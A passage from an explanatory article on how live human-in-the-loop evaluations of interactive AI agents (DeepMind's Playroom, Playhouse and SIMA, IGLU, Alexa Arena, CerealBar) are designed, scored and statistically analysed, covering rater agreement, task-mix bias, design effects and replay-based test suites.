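All five did better live, although Gao and colleagues designed the live missions to be more complex. They attribute the better results to dialogue, which helps the agent understand the goal and the user learn what the agent cannot do. The comparison is confounded, because live users also had hints in the rooms and the teams had built their agents for the live competition. Still, dismissing SlugJARVIS because of its 3.7% would have been a mistake.

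User ratings did not always rise and fall with success rates. Between the second and third weeks, SlugJARVIS's success rate fell from 67% to 50%, while its average rating rose from 4.10 to 4.19.

### Live instructions and instructions written afterwards

Datasets with similar descriptions can come from very different situations, as this table shows.

| Collection | Where the instructions came from | Live pair |
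|---|---|---|
| Playroom and Playhouse | A setter instructed a solver in the same simulated space | Yes |
| IGLU, 127 games | A setter instructed whoever took the next turn, perhaps much later | No |
| IGLU, 8,136 single instructions | A person described what they had just built | No |
| Alexa Arena, 9,132 sessions | Annotators described a video of a program's solution | No |
| Greenlands and Alexa Arena live tests | A person instructed an agent and saw the result | Yes |

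Instructions written afterwards have a practical advantage. In Alexa Arena, every task has a known solution, and three people describe the same actions in different words. But the annotators are describing actions that have already worked, so they have no reason to write "no, the other one" or to break a failed request into smaller steps. Mohanty and colleagues noticed that live participants gave specific instructions when correcting an agent's errors, which the researchers' automatic test did not capture. The live agents also tended to act sensibly for the first few turns and then at random. They were poor builders in any case, but training them mostly on single instructions probably added to the problem.

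The sessions differ even more in how often questions were asked. Alexa Arena's sessions contain 46,233 question-and-answer pairs, almost one for every instruction, because the procedure called for a question each time. In the IGLU games, solvers asked about one question for every six instructions. An agent that learned when to ask from the Alexa Arena dialogues would ask about nearly every instruction, unless its developers used the annotators' separate judgement of whether each question was necessary.

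The 127 IGLU games fall in between. Each setter saw what the previous solver had built and could correct it, so the instructions reflect earlier mistakes. But a setter could not interrupt a solver who was about to remove the wrong block, and the time between turns does not measure how long a person would wait for an answer.

### Consent, pay and safety

DeepMind's participants received consent forms under the company's review procedure for research with human subjects, and earned a fixed hourly rate. Mohanty and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and consent from 230 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid the workers $15 an hour and collected no personally identifiable information. Alexa Arena's annotators worked through the same marketplace under its standard participation agreement and earned $1 for a task of about three minutes,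 roughly $20 an hour.

Paying people by the task rewards them for finishing quickly, which may have contributed to the errors in Alexa Arena's first sessions. Paying setters by the hour removes that incentive but gives them little reason to hurry.

None of these participants was near a physical robot, so the main risks came from what people typed. Playroom participants did not know who their partner was, which gave some privacy, but they could still type a person's name into the chat. DeepMind called for close monitoring of free-form Playhouse instructions for ethical concerns.

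### What to save for a later replay

A video is enough for rating a session but not for repeating it with a different solver, because the new solver has to act in the environment. To repeat the session, researchers need the environment's starting state, the setter's actions at every step, and each message with the time it appeared. If the new solver takes over partway through, they also need the exact state at that point.

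The IGLU format is a simple example. Each record of a solver's turn gives the game and step numbers, the player's position and direction of view, any question the solver asked, and the type and coordinates of every block at the end of the turn. A "tape" lists the events in order. One line might record an attempt to place a block, and the next the resulting change in the world. In a world of fixed blocks, these details are almost enough to rebuild the scene.

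Alexa Arena stores each mission's starting state and goal in a file that people can read and edit. After every action, the simulator reports the state of the robot and the objects, whether the action worked, and whether the robot has met the goal.

The Playhouse was harder to restore because its objects could roll, topple or be in someone's hand. Its physics were also not entirely deterministic, so replaying the key presses from the start could leave a ball in a slightly different place. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the software for saving and restoring exact states took significant engineering work, especially as the environment grew more sophisticated.

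Researchers also need to keep the original log after they prepare a copy for training. The Playroom group shortened every long pause in its training data to two steps, which is sensible when players are idle most of the time. But in a replay from that copy, the setter would walk and speak far too early.

Outside a simulation, even a complete log may not be enough to restore an environment to an earlier state. DeepMind's team thought that doing this precisely would probably be intractable. For example, a robot's log can give the position of every cup on a table, but someone still has to move the cups back to those positions.

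## How success is judged in a live session

A setter and a later rater may disagree about whether a solver succeeded. In the magenta table game, DeepMind's group judged by the wording of the instruction and accepted the keyboard. A setter scoring that game could reasonably have called it a failure, because the aeroplane never left the floor.

Raters in that experiment had little chance of knowing what the setter meant. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains that they watched each solver through the solver's own camera, starting from the setter's first message. They also could not see the setter's prompt. For example, anyone rating the magenta table game would not have seen the setter look at the aeroplane.

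Setters can misjudge success in other ways. They watch through their own robot's camera, so they may not see what a solver does round the corner of an L-shaped room. They see each event only once, while a rater can rewind. They may be wrong about the answer to their own question, for instance if they asked how many ducks were in the room and missed one behind a chair. They may also be forgiving when they know they worded an instruction carelessly.

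Giving raters written rules makes their verdicts more uniform but occasionally odd. DeepMind's group required the solver's first message to be correct, and ended each clip five seconds after that message or 60 seconds after the instruction, whichever came first. The group chose these limits because more than 95% of games between people finished within them. Under these rules, an agent that called a duck green and then corrected itself to blue failed, as did one that took 70 seconds to fetch a ball. A live setter might have accepted both. Under the rules as written, a solver who typed "OK" before a long task would also fail, because the clip would end before the work was done.

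Many raters can judge the same recording, so researchers can measure how often they disagree. A session has only one setter, so nobody else can give a proper second opinion on what the setter meant. Researchers could usefully have raters score sessions that setters have already scored, then look at the episodes on which the two differ. If most of these involve vague instructions, like the one about the magenta table, the problem is the wording. If raters keep passing solvers who dropped the object a moment later, the raters need better scoring instructions.

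The choice of judge also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants a helpful household robot should care most about the setter's verdict, because a robot that keeps bringing the wrong toy is annoying even if each request was ambiguous. A rater is fairer for testing whether an agent understands "next to", because the rater, like the agent, has only the setter's words to interpret.

### Three live evaluations

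In 2020, raters scored 27,895 games between human setters and four agents, about 7,000 per agent. The best agent succeeded in 59.01% of games, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point. It did slightly better at physical tasks (60.10%) than at answering questions (57.25%).

In 2021, testing moved to the Playhouse, and the setters themselves judged MIA, DeepMind's first Playhouse agent. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that MIA succeeded over 70% of the time, 75% as often as human solvers in the same position. The abstract instead gives MIA's success rate as "75% of the time", which seems to be a mix-up of the two figures.

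The team also used live verdicts to compare versions of the agent trained for different lengths of time. A common method is to stop training when the agent best predicts human actions in new recordings. Live setters judged every version stopped at that point worse than the same model trained for longer.

By 2022 the team had improved the agent with human feedback, and setters gave a yes-or-no verdict after each instruction. The improved agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than an agent trained by the 2021 method. That comparison is stronger evidence of progress than one between results from different years. The team also measured speed, as the time from each instruction to the moment the setter judged the task complete. The improved agent was faster, especially at physical tasks.

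*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the agent's performance as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others. Rounding a figure close to 92.5% up in some places and down in others would explain the difference.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Playroom | Playhouse | Playhouse |
| Judge | Raters, from recordings | Setters | Setters |
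| Best agent's success rate | 59.01% | Over 70% | 89% |
| Human success rate | 93.27% on physical tasks | About 93% or slightly more* | About 96%* |
| Agent's rate as a share of the human rate | 64% on physical tasks* | 75% | 92% or 93% |

Figures marked with an asterisk are derived from the others. The 2020 comparison covers only physical tasks, because the group published an exact human rate for those.

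The environment and the judge both changed after 2020, so the three success rates can't be read as steady progress on one test. Playhouse agents had to find their way between rooms, which probably made the tasks harder, but setters may have been more lenient than raters. Sampling error and changes in the task mix can also shift a success rate from one round to the next.

### How often raters agree

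To check its raters, DeepMind's group had several people score some of the same episodes. It took the majority verdict as correct, counted ties as failures, and calculated the share of individual verdicts that matched the majority. The text of the 2020 paper reports 87.56% agreement when raters judged human solvers and 91.88% when they judged human setters, who had to give an instruction that fitted the prompt and the room.

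A table in the appendix gives the same two numbers the other way round. The table is probably right, judging by its figures for weak agents. One agent that could not see succeeded as a solver only 2.27% of the time, so raters would easily agree about its attempts, and the table gives 98.22% agreement for it as a solver and 87.69% as a setter. Either way, roughly one verdict in ten differed from the majority. The group did not try to separate honest disagreement, for example about whether a ball was "near" a bed, from mistakes.

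Agreement with the majority sounds better than it is, because each rater's own verdict helps to form the majority. Suppose three raters toss coins instead of watching the video. All three match a quarter of the time, and otherwise two out of three do, so average agreement is

$$\frac14 \times 1 + \frac34 \times \frac23 = 0.75.$$

Raters who judged by coin toss would agree with their panel's majority 75% of the time on average in a panel of three, and about 69% in a panel of five. Agreement of 88% is well above both figures, but 75% from a panel of three would be no better than chance.

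Plain agreement also depends on how often the solver succeeds. Raters marked 93.27% of human solvers' physical tasks as successful, so a rater could score well by passing everything. The group therefore also reported balanced accuracy, which DeepMind used again to check its raters in 2022:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac12\left(\frac{c_S}{n_S} + \frac{c_F}{n_F}\right).$$

Here $n_S$ and $n_F$ are the numbers of episodes that the majority marked as successes and failures, and $c_S$ and $c_F$ are how many of each the rater marked correctly.

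Imagine 1,000 episodes, of which 930 are successes and 70 are failures. A lazy rater who passes everything gets 930 right, for a plain accuracy of 93%. A careful rater who correctly identifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures gets 837 + 63 = 900 right, for a plain accuracy of only 90%. Plain accuracy ranks the lazy rater higher. Balanced accuracy gives the lazy rater

$$\frac12\left(\frac{930}{930} + \frac{0}{70}\right) = 50\%$$

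and the careful one 90%. The careful rater is obviously the one to keep, since the point of rating is to find the failures.

The same problem occurs in reverse with very bad agents. Raters agreed 98.22% of the time on the agent that could not see, but balanced accuracy was only 84.33% because they often disagreed about its few successes. In the table, balanced accuracy is 88.24% for human solvers and 86.32% for the best agent, so raters were about equally reliable on both, which matters when researchers compare an agent with people.

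### What a human baseline corrects and what it hides

A success rate of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do, since the controls may be awkward or the setter may ask for a toy that isn't there. If one instruction in 20 is impossible, even a perfect solver can't get above 95%. DeepMind's team therefore had people play the solver under similar conditions and divided the agent's success rate by the human rate. An agent that scores 76% where people score 95% has a relative score of 80%. This corrects for any difficulty that reduces both rates in the same proportion.

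The relative score can make the remaining gap look small. In 2022 the agent reached 92% or 93% of the human success rate, but it still failed 11% of the time. People failed 3.3% or 4.3% of the time, depending on which figure is right, so the agent failed 2.6 to 3.4 times as often. Someone who gives a robot 100 instructions a day would notice if it failed 11 of them instead of about four.

Mistakes by the judges can also flatter the agent. Suppose people really succeed 98% of the time and an agent 60%, but raters recognise only 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The measured human rate is

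$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 88.4\%,$$

and by the same calculation the agent's is 58%. Its relative score rises from 61% to 66%, although its behaviour has not changed. Rating errors hurt the better player more, because a player who nearly always succeeds has many successes to lose and few failures that a rater could mistakenly pass.

An agent can beat the human baseline and still be unreliable. After two rounds of training on human feedback about building towers, DeepMind's agent scored better than people on recorded tower-building situations. Ordinary participants could be clumsy with the controls, so a practised player's score would be a more informative baseline for such a task.

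### Judging agents in commercial games

Human judges still assessed DeepMind's later agents for commercial video games, SIMA and SIMA 2, but nobody set tasks live in the main tests. Each task in the 2024 SIMA tests combined a saved position in a game with an instruction written in advance. According to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, the researchers compiled the instructions for human judging from common English verbs and from verbs that came up while people played the games or tried out the agent. Counting those that programs scored, there were 1,485 tasks in seven environments.

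Programs could score some tasks in these games by reading on-screen messages, such as a notice that the player had collected wood. They could not judge an instruction like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", so DeepMind showed recordings of such tasks to people who had played the game for at least 16 hours. A judge without that experience might not know which of the many menus in *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game, the agent had to open.

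Five judges typically rated each video. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. But adding judges doesn't help when they all miss the same thing. Five judges of the magenta table game would probably all have passed the keyboard, and nobody would have learned anything about the aeroplane from their agreement.

The judges also had to fail the agent if it did something irrelevant first, even if it later completed the task. The Playroom rules had set this requirement for a solver's first answer, and here it was extended to actions. Without this rule, an agent could pass by opening every menu until it reached the right one. But a person using the agent would probably forgive one wrong menu, so such a strict success rate may understate how useful the agent is.

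People also did badly under the strict rule. DeepMind had experienced players attempt a set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, without telling the judges that the players were human. The players succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA. Some apparently failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as one player who opened the starship menu before recharging a mining beam. The researchers added that even a perfect player might not reach 100%, because judges disagree about ambiguous tasks.

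SIMA's relative score on these tasks is 57%, which is its 34% success rate divided by the human rate of 60%. If the strict rule lowered the human rate proportionally more than SIMA's, a more lenient rule would give a lower relative score. For example, if more lenient judges had passed 90% of the human attempts and 40% of SIMA's, the relative score would have been 44%. The experienced players may well have had more habits that the strict rule penalized, such as routinely checking a menu, but we can't tell from the published rates.

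The same test included an agent that DeepMind had trained without any instructions. It succeeded 11% of the time by doing whatever seemed likely in each scene, which gives it 18% of the human level for no understanding of language at all. Counting from 11% instead of zero, SIMA covered

$$\frac{34-11}{60-11} \approx 47\%$$

of the distance to the human players. A low score for such an agent also helps to validate the tasks. If a scene contains only a knife, a chopping board and a carrot, an agent can guess what to do, so the researchers tried to choose scenes that allowed several different actions.

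### Comparing SIMA 2 with people

*SIMA 2* reports tests in six commercial games, with five independent ratings per video. Programs again scored the tasks they could, but by stricter criteria. Some tasks now required an on-screen message to stay visible for several seconds, which rewarded an agent for stopping when it had finished. Others limited how many actions the agent could take after success. An agent that wanders off after completing a task causes problems in a live session, where the next instruction may depend on where it is standing.

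In the environments it trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded on average about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players. This was true whether people or programs judged success. The team ran both agents on new tests that were harder than those of 2024, so the first SIMA's score fell even though the agent hadn't changed. Comparing SIMA 2's score with the first SIMA's published score would have understated the improvement.

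The team reported human scores both with and without the agent's time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection was slow, or the controls were awkward. In combat tasks, human scores rose substantially without the limits. Dividing the agent's score by the time-limited human score therefore gives the agent credit for reacting quickly. The human score without time limits is closer to what a person can do.

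When a task had several steps, SIMA 2 received each instruction after completing the previous one, but the human players saw the whole list at the start. They could plan ahead but had to keep track of where they were.

Choosing a human baseline is even harder in a game that the agent has never seen. Experienced players would have an unfair advantage, and the team found that beginners had learned much of how a game worked after two or three tasks. It therefore measured only first attempts by people who had played other video games but not the ones tested. They succeeded at about 32% of 25 tasks in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and about 19% of 16 tasks in *Minecraft*.

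The human success rates in DeepMind's tests vary enormously.

| Test | Human players | Judge | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playhouse, 2022 | Participants playing the solver | Setters | About 96% |
| Playroom physical tasks, 2020 | Participants playing the solver | Raters | 93% |
| *No Man's Sky*, 2024 | Experienced players | Strict expert judges | 60% |
| *ASKA*, 2025 | Newcomers on their first attempt | Program | 32% |
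| *Minecraft*, 2025 | Newcomers on their first attempt | Program | 19% |

An agent at "human level" could fail one task in 25 or four in five, depending on how often the human players succeed. The phrase means little unless the researchers also report the human success rate, the players' experience and the time limit.

People still gave SIMA 2 live instructions, but mainly to demonstrate what it could do. The team guided it through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, an adventure game it had not trained on, and recorded the milestones it reached. This showed that the agent could make progress with someone directing it. But the demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, because it has no verdict on each instruction. Team members may also have been better than ordinary users at phrasing instructions the agent could follow.

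The SIMA 2 team warned against reading too much into direct comparisons between the agent and people, because they failed in different ways. People were more likely to run out of time, while the agent was more likely to search badly. If both score 50%, a longer time limit might raise the human score considerably but barely help an agent that keeps looking in the wrong place.

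## Why success rates from live sessions can mislead

People setting tasks in DeepMind's Playhouse tests gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, a shift that *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes as subtle. Someone who has watched an agent fail three times to put a duck on a shelf may well ask it to go to the bed next. The weak agent then gets a higher success rate than it would have on a better agent's tasks.

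### How the task mix changes the score

An agent's overall success rate depends on which tasks it gets and how well it does on each type:

$$S_a = \sum_k w_{a,k}\, s_{a,k}$$

Here $w_{a,k}$ is the share of agent $a$'s tasks that are of type $k$, and $s_{a,k}$ is the agent's success rate on that type. The shares depend on the agent because setters choose tasks partly based on what they have seen it do.

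In this invented example, agent A is better than agent B at both easy and hard tasks, but setters give B more of the easy ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 85% |
| Success on hard tasks | 50% | 40% |
| Share of easy tasks | 50% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 70% | 76% |
| Success rate if half the tasks are easy | 70% | 62.5% |

B's measured rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%, which is higher than A's 70%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If half of B's tasks were easy, it would score 7.5 points less than A, but its easier mix adds 13.5 points and puts it 6 points ahead. Running more sessions would not help, because B would still score 76%.

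B's 76% success rate is a fair estimate of how often B satisfies people who have learned to ask little of it, but it doesn't measure how much B can do. Out of every 100 instructions, A completes 25 hard tasks and B completes 8.

### How much people adapt

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) measured how an agent adapted while playing CerealBar, a game in which a person and an agent collect matching sets of cards in a simulated world. The person gives instructions and the agent follows them. The researchers ran 11 rounds and retrained the agent after each one on feedback from the people giving the instructions. Raters judged a sample of the instructions, and the agent's success rate on them rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

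The setters had been learning too, so Suhr and Artzi brought back the original agent and ran it alongside the final one, assigning agents at random without telling setters which they had. The original agent now scored 70.4%, 3.7 points higher than before even though it had not changed, and the final agent scored 83.6%. The researchers attributed roughly 20% of the total improvement to the setters. This share is uncertain because the 70.4% comes from only 400 instructions, and sampling error could move the 3.7-point gain by four or five points either way. The 13-point gap between the two agents is much more certain.

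The task mix changed over the 11 rounds, but not as DeepMind's observation would suggest. As the agent improved, instructions to collect several cards at once, which are relatively hard, fell from 6.5% to 3.7% of the total. Suhr and Artzi suggest that setters avoided them because one mistake could require several corrections. Instructions involving no cards also fell, from 12.0% to 7.7%, probably because they were an inefficient way to score points. Even if the agent had failed every multi-card instruction and completed every single-card one, replacing the first kind with the second would have added only 2.8 percentage points to the success rate, so most of the agent's improvement must have had other causes.

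People also adapt when they all have the same task. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. They assigned each person at random to an older or newer generator without saying which, and a program measured how closely the results matched the target. People with the newer generator did better. To find out why, the researchers fed the older generator's prompts into the newer one and split the improvement in quality $Q$ into two parts:

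$$\Delta Q = \underbrace{Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{old}}) - Q(\text{old}, p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better generator}} + \underbrace{Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{new}}) - Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better prompts}}$$

The prompts that people wrote while using each generator are $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$. The better generator accounted for 51% of the improvement and the better prompts for 49%. An image generator doesn't act in an environment, so these percentages may not apply to agents. But they show that giving everyone the same task does not keep people's behaviour constant. In the task-mix formula, the success rates $s$ still depend on how people phrase their requests, even when the shares $w$ are fixed.

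For language-model agents, the evidence comes mostly from records of ordinary use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. They used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active individual users who sent at least one request that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who sent at least one eight-hour request rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Part of the increase may come from people sending more requests, since a user is counted after sending just one long request in a month.

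*Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, reports a similar change at 500 companies that use the programming tool Cursor. The data come from Cursor and cover July 2025 to March 2026, when much better models came out. Messages about complex work increased by 68% and messages about simple work by 22%, so the ratio of complex to simple rose by about 38%. Developers first used the better models to do more of the same work, and moved to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. A participant who uses an agent for five minutes will show little of this slower adaptation.

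People also choose which agent gets a task. In a survey of developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 38% said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. An agent that people consider weak may have a good success rate in everyday use because people give it only easy tasks.

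In its January report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared the length of task at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time in three settings. Measured in hours of human work, this was about two hours on a fixed set of tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about 3.5 hours for requests through Anthropic's programming interface, and about 19 hours for conversations in its consumer app. Anthropic points out that users bring tasks they expect to work, which may help explain the difference, and that they can also break a long job into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Lenient scoring may also have contributed, because Claude itself judged whether the conversations had succeeded.

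### Differences between participants and over time

The same agent can get different scores from different people, and from the same person in different sessions. Practice is one reason. Anthropic's report *Learning curves* (March 2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference fell to about 3 points when the researchers compared people only within the same narrow kind of task, so experienced users' choice of tasks explains some of it. When the researchers also adjusted for the model, country and type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

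The remaining difference doesn't prove that users improved with practice, because early users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who had poor results may have left before the researchers took their sample. A live test that recruits regular users has the same problem, so its success rate may overstate how well newcomers would do.

Raters also vary in how strict they are. DeepMind's team reviewed 100 recorded attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures. The player was at fault in 59 of them, most often for not attempting the task. The other 41 failures resulted from the raters' judgements. Raters made a mistake in 11 cases, judged an ambiguous answer in 15, such as the name of a pinkish colour, and were too strict in 15. Some of the overly strict raters failed a player for typing an unnecessary message, or rejected a row of potted plants because the pots were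 lying on their sides.

Strict verdicts could lower the success rate considerably. The average participant scored about 73% on these recorded situations, so about 27% of attempts counted as failures. If 41% of those failures were really successes, the score would rise to about 84%. A setter who judges live can be strict in the same ways, and nobody else checks the verdict. Participants' ages and dialects may also affect the results.

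Slow changes over months are a particular problem for teams that test each new version of an agent as it appears. If Suhr and Artzi had retested the original CerealBar agent under a new name, they would have measured a 3.7-point improvement even though the program was identical. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* warns that the content of live sessions may shift over time, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

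The instructions researchers give participants also affect success rates. Suppose two agents both complete 90% of easy tasks, but one completes 50% of hard tasks and the other 30%. If cooperative participants choose easy tasks 90% of the time, the agents score 86% and 84%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. If participants look for failures and choose easy tasks only 10% of the time, the scores are 54% and 36%. This could explain why DeepMind's two training methods looked equally good on ordinary requests in 2022 but not on challenging ones.

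### Why 7,700 judgements are not independent

At 3.5 instructions each, the 2,200 or so episodes in a typical DeepMind live evaluation make about 7,700 judgements. If they were all independent and the agent succeeded 75% of the time, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{7700}} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point. But one participant may judge a hundred instructions. If that person is strict or likes difficult tasks, all hundred results will tend to be low, so they contain less information than results from a hundred different people.

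The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of judgements per participant and $\rho$ measures how much more alike two judgements from one participant are than two from different participants. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each participant's judgements are all identical. Dividing the number of judgements by $D$ gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would be equally precise.

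For illustration, suppose 77 participants each give 100 instructions, and $\rho$ is 0.05. (These are invented numbers, not DeepMind's.) With an average success rate of 75%, this $\rho$ means that participants' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so 65% with one person and 85% with another would be unremarkable. The design effect is

$$D = 1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95,$$

and the effective sample size is 7,700 / 5.95, or about 1,300. The confidence interval widens from ±1 to ±2.4 points. If two agents have separate groups of participants, the interval for the difference between them is about ±3.3 points.

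Asking the same people for more judgements would hardly help. If the 77 participants gave 200 instructions each, they would provide 15,400 judgements, but the effective sample size would rise only to about 1,400. Recruiting another 77 people to give 100 instructions each would take the same number of sessions and raise the effective sample size to about 2,600.

A correlation can also be much higher than 0.05. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, asked models 120 questions 20 times each. Answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was therefore 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

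The design-effect formula assumes that each participant gives about the same number of judgements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a calculation that works directly from the scores and allows for groups of different sizes. For large samples it amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements, $\bar{s}$ the overall average and $s_{i,c}$ the $i$-th score from participant $c$. The inner sum adds up the differences between one participant's scores and the average. If those scores are mostly above or mostly below average, the differences accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. Miller applied the method to written tests with groups of related questions. On one reading test the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, while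 on another it was 10% larger.

The best agent's 2020 Playroom score has an interval of ±1 point, which is about what 7,000 independent games would give. The interval therefore probably leaves out most of the uncertainty due to differences between participants.

### Remedies and what they cost

Random and blind assignment prevents one agent from getting all the strict participants or all the experienced ones. It also controls for drift if the agents run during the same weeks. But once a session starts, setters can see how good the agent is and adjust their requests. Researchers could count only the first instruction a setter gives to an unidentified agent, but that would leave 2,200 of the 7,700 judgements. First instructions may also be unusual. In Codex, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour's work.

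Blind testing is also less realistic, because people normally know which agent they are using and choose tasks accordingly. It can't correct for tasks that people decided not to submit. METR (2026) had this problem in a study of whether AI speeds up programmers. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Participants who expect a weak agent might likewise hold back their most demanding tasks.

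METR considered using fixed tasks instead, or having each developer work either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks would prevent selective submission, but developers would no longer be doing work they had chosen. The second design would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but more developers opposed to working without AI might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

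Shared prompts make the task mix more similar across agents while still letting setters write their own instructions. If every agent gets the same proportion of lifting, positioning and counting prompts, setters can't avoid giving a weak agent counting tasks. But they can still ask it to count two large chairs instead of small toys scattered over three rooms. DeepMind used prompts in its live evaluations and still noticed setters shifting towards easier instructions. More specific prompts would limit this shift, but they would also rule out more of the unexpected requests that make live testing worthwhile.

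Reweighting leaves the sessions as they are and adjusts the results afterwards. In the invented example, researchers would give easy and hard tasks equal weight for both agents. They need to sort the instructions by difficulty without looking at whether the agent succeeded, or they will tend to label failed tasks as hard. They also need enough tasks of each type. If B received 1,000 tasks, only 200 were hard, and giving those 200 more weight widens B's confidence interval from about ±2.6 points to ±3.6, even with independent judgements. If setters never gave B a hard task, reweighting could not show how it would have done on one. Tasks of the same type may also differ between agents. If B's "hard" tasks are easier than A's, B's reweighted rate of 62.5% is still too high.

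Having the same participants test several agents cancels out much of the difference in strictness. In another CerealBar experiment, Suhr and Artzi ran five versions of their agent at the same time and gave each participant a random order in which to play with them. When the same people test two agents, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

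where $r$ is the correlation between the two agents' scores across participants. If both standard errors are 1.2 points and $r$ is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.7 points to 1.2. The drawback is that participants carry over what they learned from one agent to the next. An average agent may also seem impressive after a terrible one, and one of the five CerealBar versions began with a success rate of only 34.8%. Random ordering spreads these effects among the agents but doesn't remove them. Everyday users who spend months with one agent have a different experience again.

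Researchers can remove differences in the task mix altogether by giving two agents the same task or by replaying fixed scenarios.

Calculating errors by participant doesn't make the sessions less realistic, but it can't correct a biased score. It would only put a wider interval around B's misleading 76%. The usual formulas also need enough participants. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups and notes that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. Another method, which Johnston and colleagues used with Codex users, is to resample whole participants. The computer repeatedly draws a new sample of people from the original one, keeps each person's results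 together, and records how much the average changes. With only a dozen participants, though, one unusually strict person can still have a large effect, and the best solution is to recruit more people.

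## Replaying recorded sessions to test new agents

If the setter's side of a session is a recording, every agent gets the same instructions in the same rooms, and the setter can't go easier on a weak agent. DeepMind tested agents this way in 2020 with setter replay, in which a new agent acts freely as solver while the software repeats a recorded setter's movements and messages. The recordings came from episodes held out of training, and raters judged the videos with the same tools they used for live games.

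*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that the best agent succeeded in 57.02% of replayed episodes and 59.01% of live ones. The difference is 2.0 points, give or take 1.4 if all the judgements were independent, so it is small but may well be real. The researchers suggest the difference arises because a live setter can step out of the agent's way, while a replayed setter follows the recorded person's path and may bump into the object the agent is about to pick up. The agent did slightly better with live setters even though it had practised with replayed ones during training, and so was used to a partner who took no notice of it.

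Replay also ranked the agents in the same order as live testing. Almost any sensible method would have done so, because the main agents' replay scores were far apart (about 20%, 37%, 47% and 57%).

The group left out the prompts "do two things in a row" and "hand me", so the close match between 57% and 59% applies only to tasks in which the setter hardly matters after giving the instruction.

### The Standardised Test Suite

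In 2022 DeepMind turned replay into a fixed test, the Standardised Test Suite. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes the procedure:

1. The researchers choose scenarios. They searched a month of prompted sessions between people, none of it used for training, and picked ten scenarios for each of 16 categories.
2. The software replays the context, which is the part of the session leading up to the task. The agent sees and hears what the recorded solver did, but the recording decides its actions.
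3. At a set point, the agent takes control. This may be when the setter gives the instruction, or later, when the recorded solver has almost reached the shelf.
4. The agent acts for a fixed time while the setter stands still, and the software records this continuation.
5. Raters skip through the video and mark the first success or the first failure, whichever comes first.
6. The researchers rank the agents by the share of continuations that succeeded.

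The second step is the main change from 2020. An agent that has to follow the recording stands exactly where the original solver stood and has the same events in its memory. If it acted freely from the beginning, it might be in another room when the recorded setter says "the chair behind you".

In one scenario, the setter says "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A successful agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion. That counts as a failure, but a researcher watching the video can see that the agent understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not how the parts of the sentence fit together.

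Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, which makes

$$16 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}600$$

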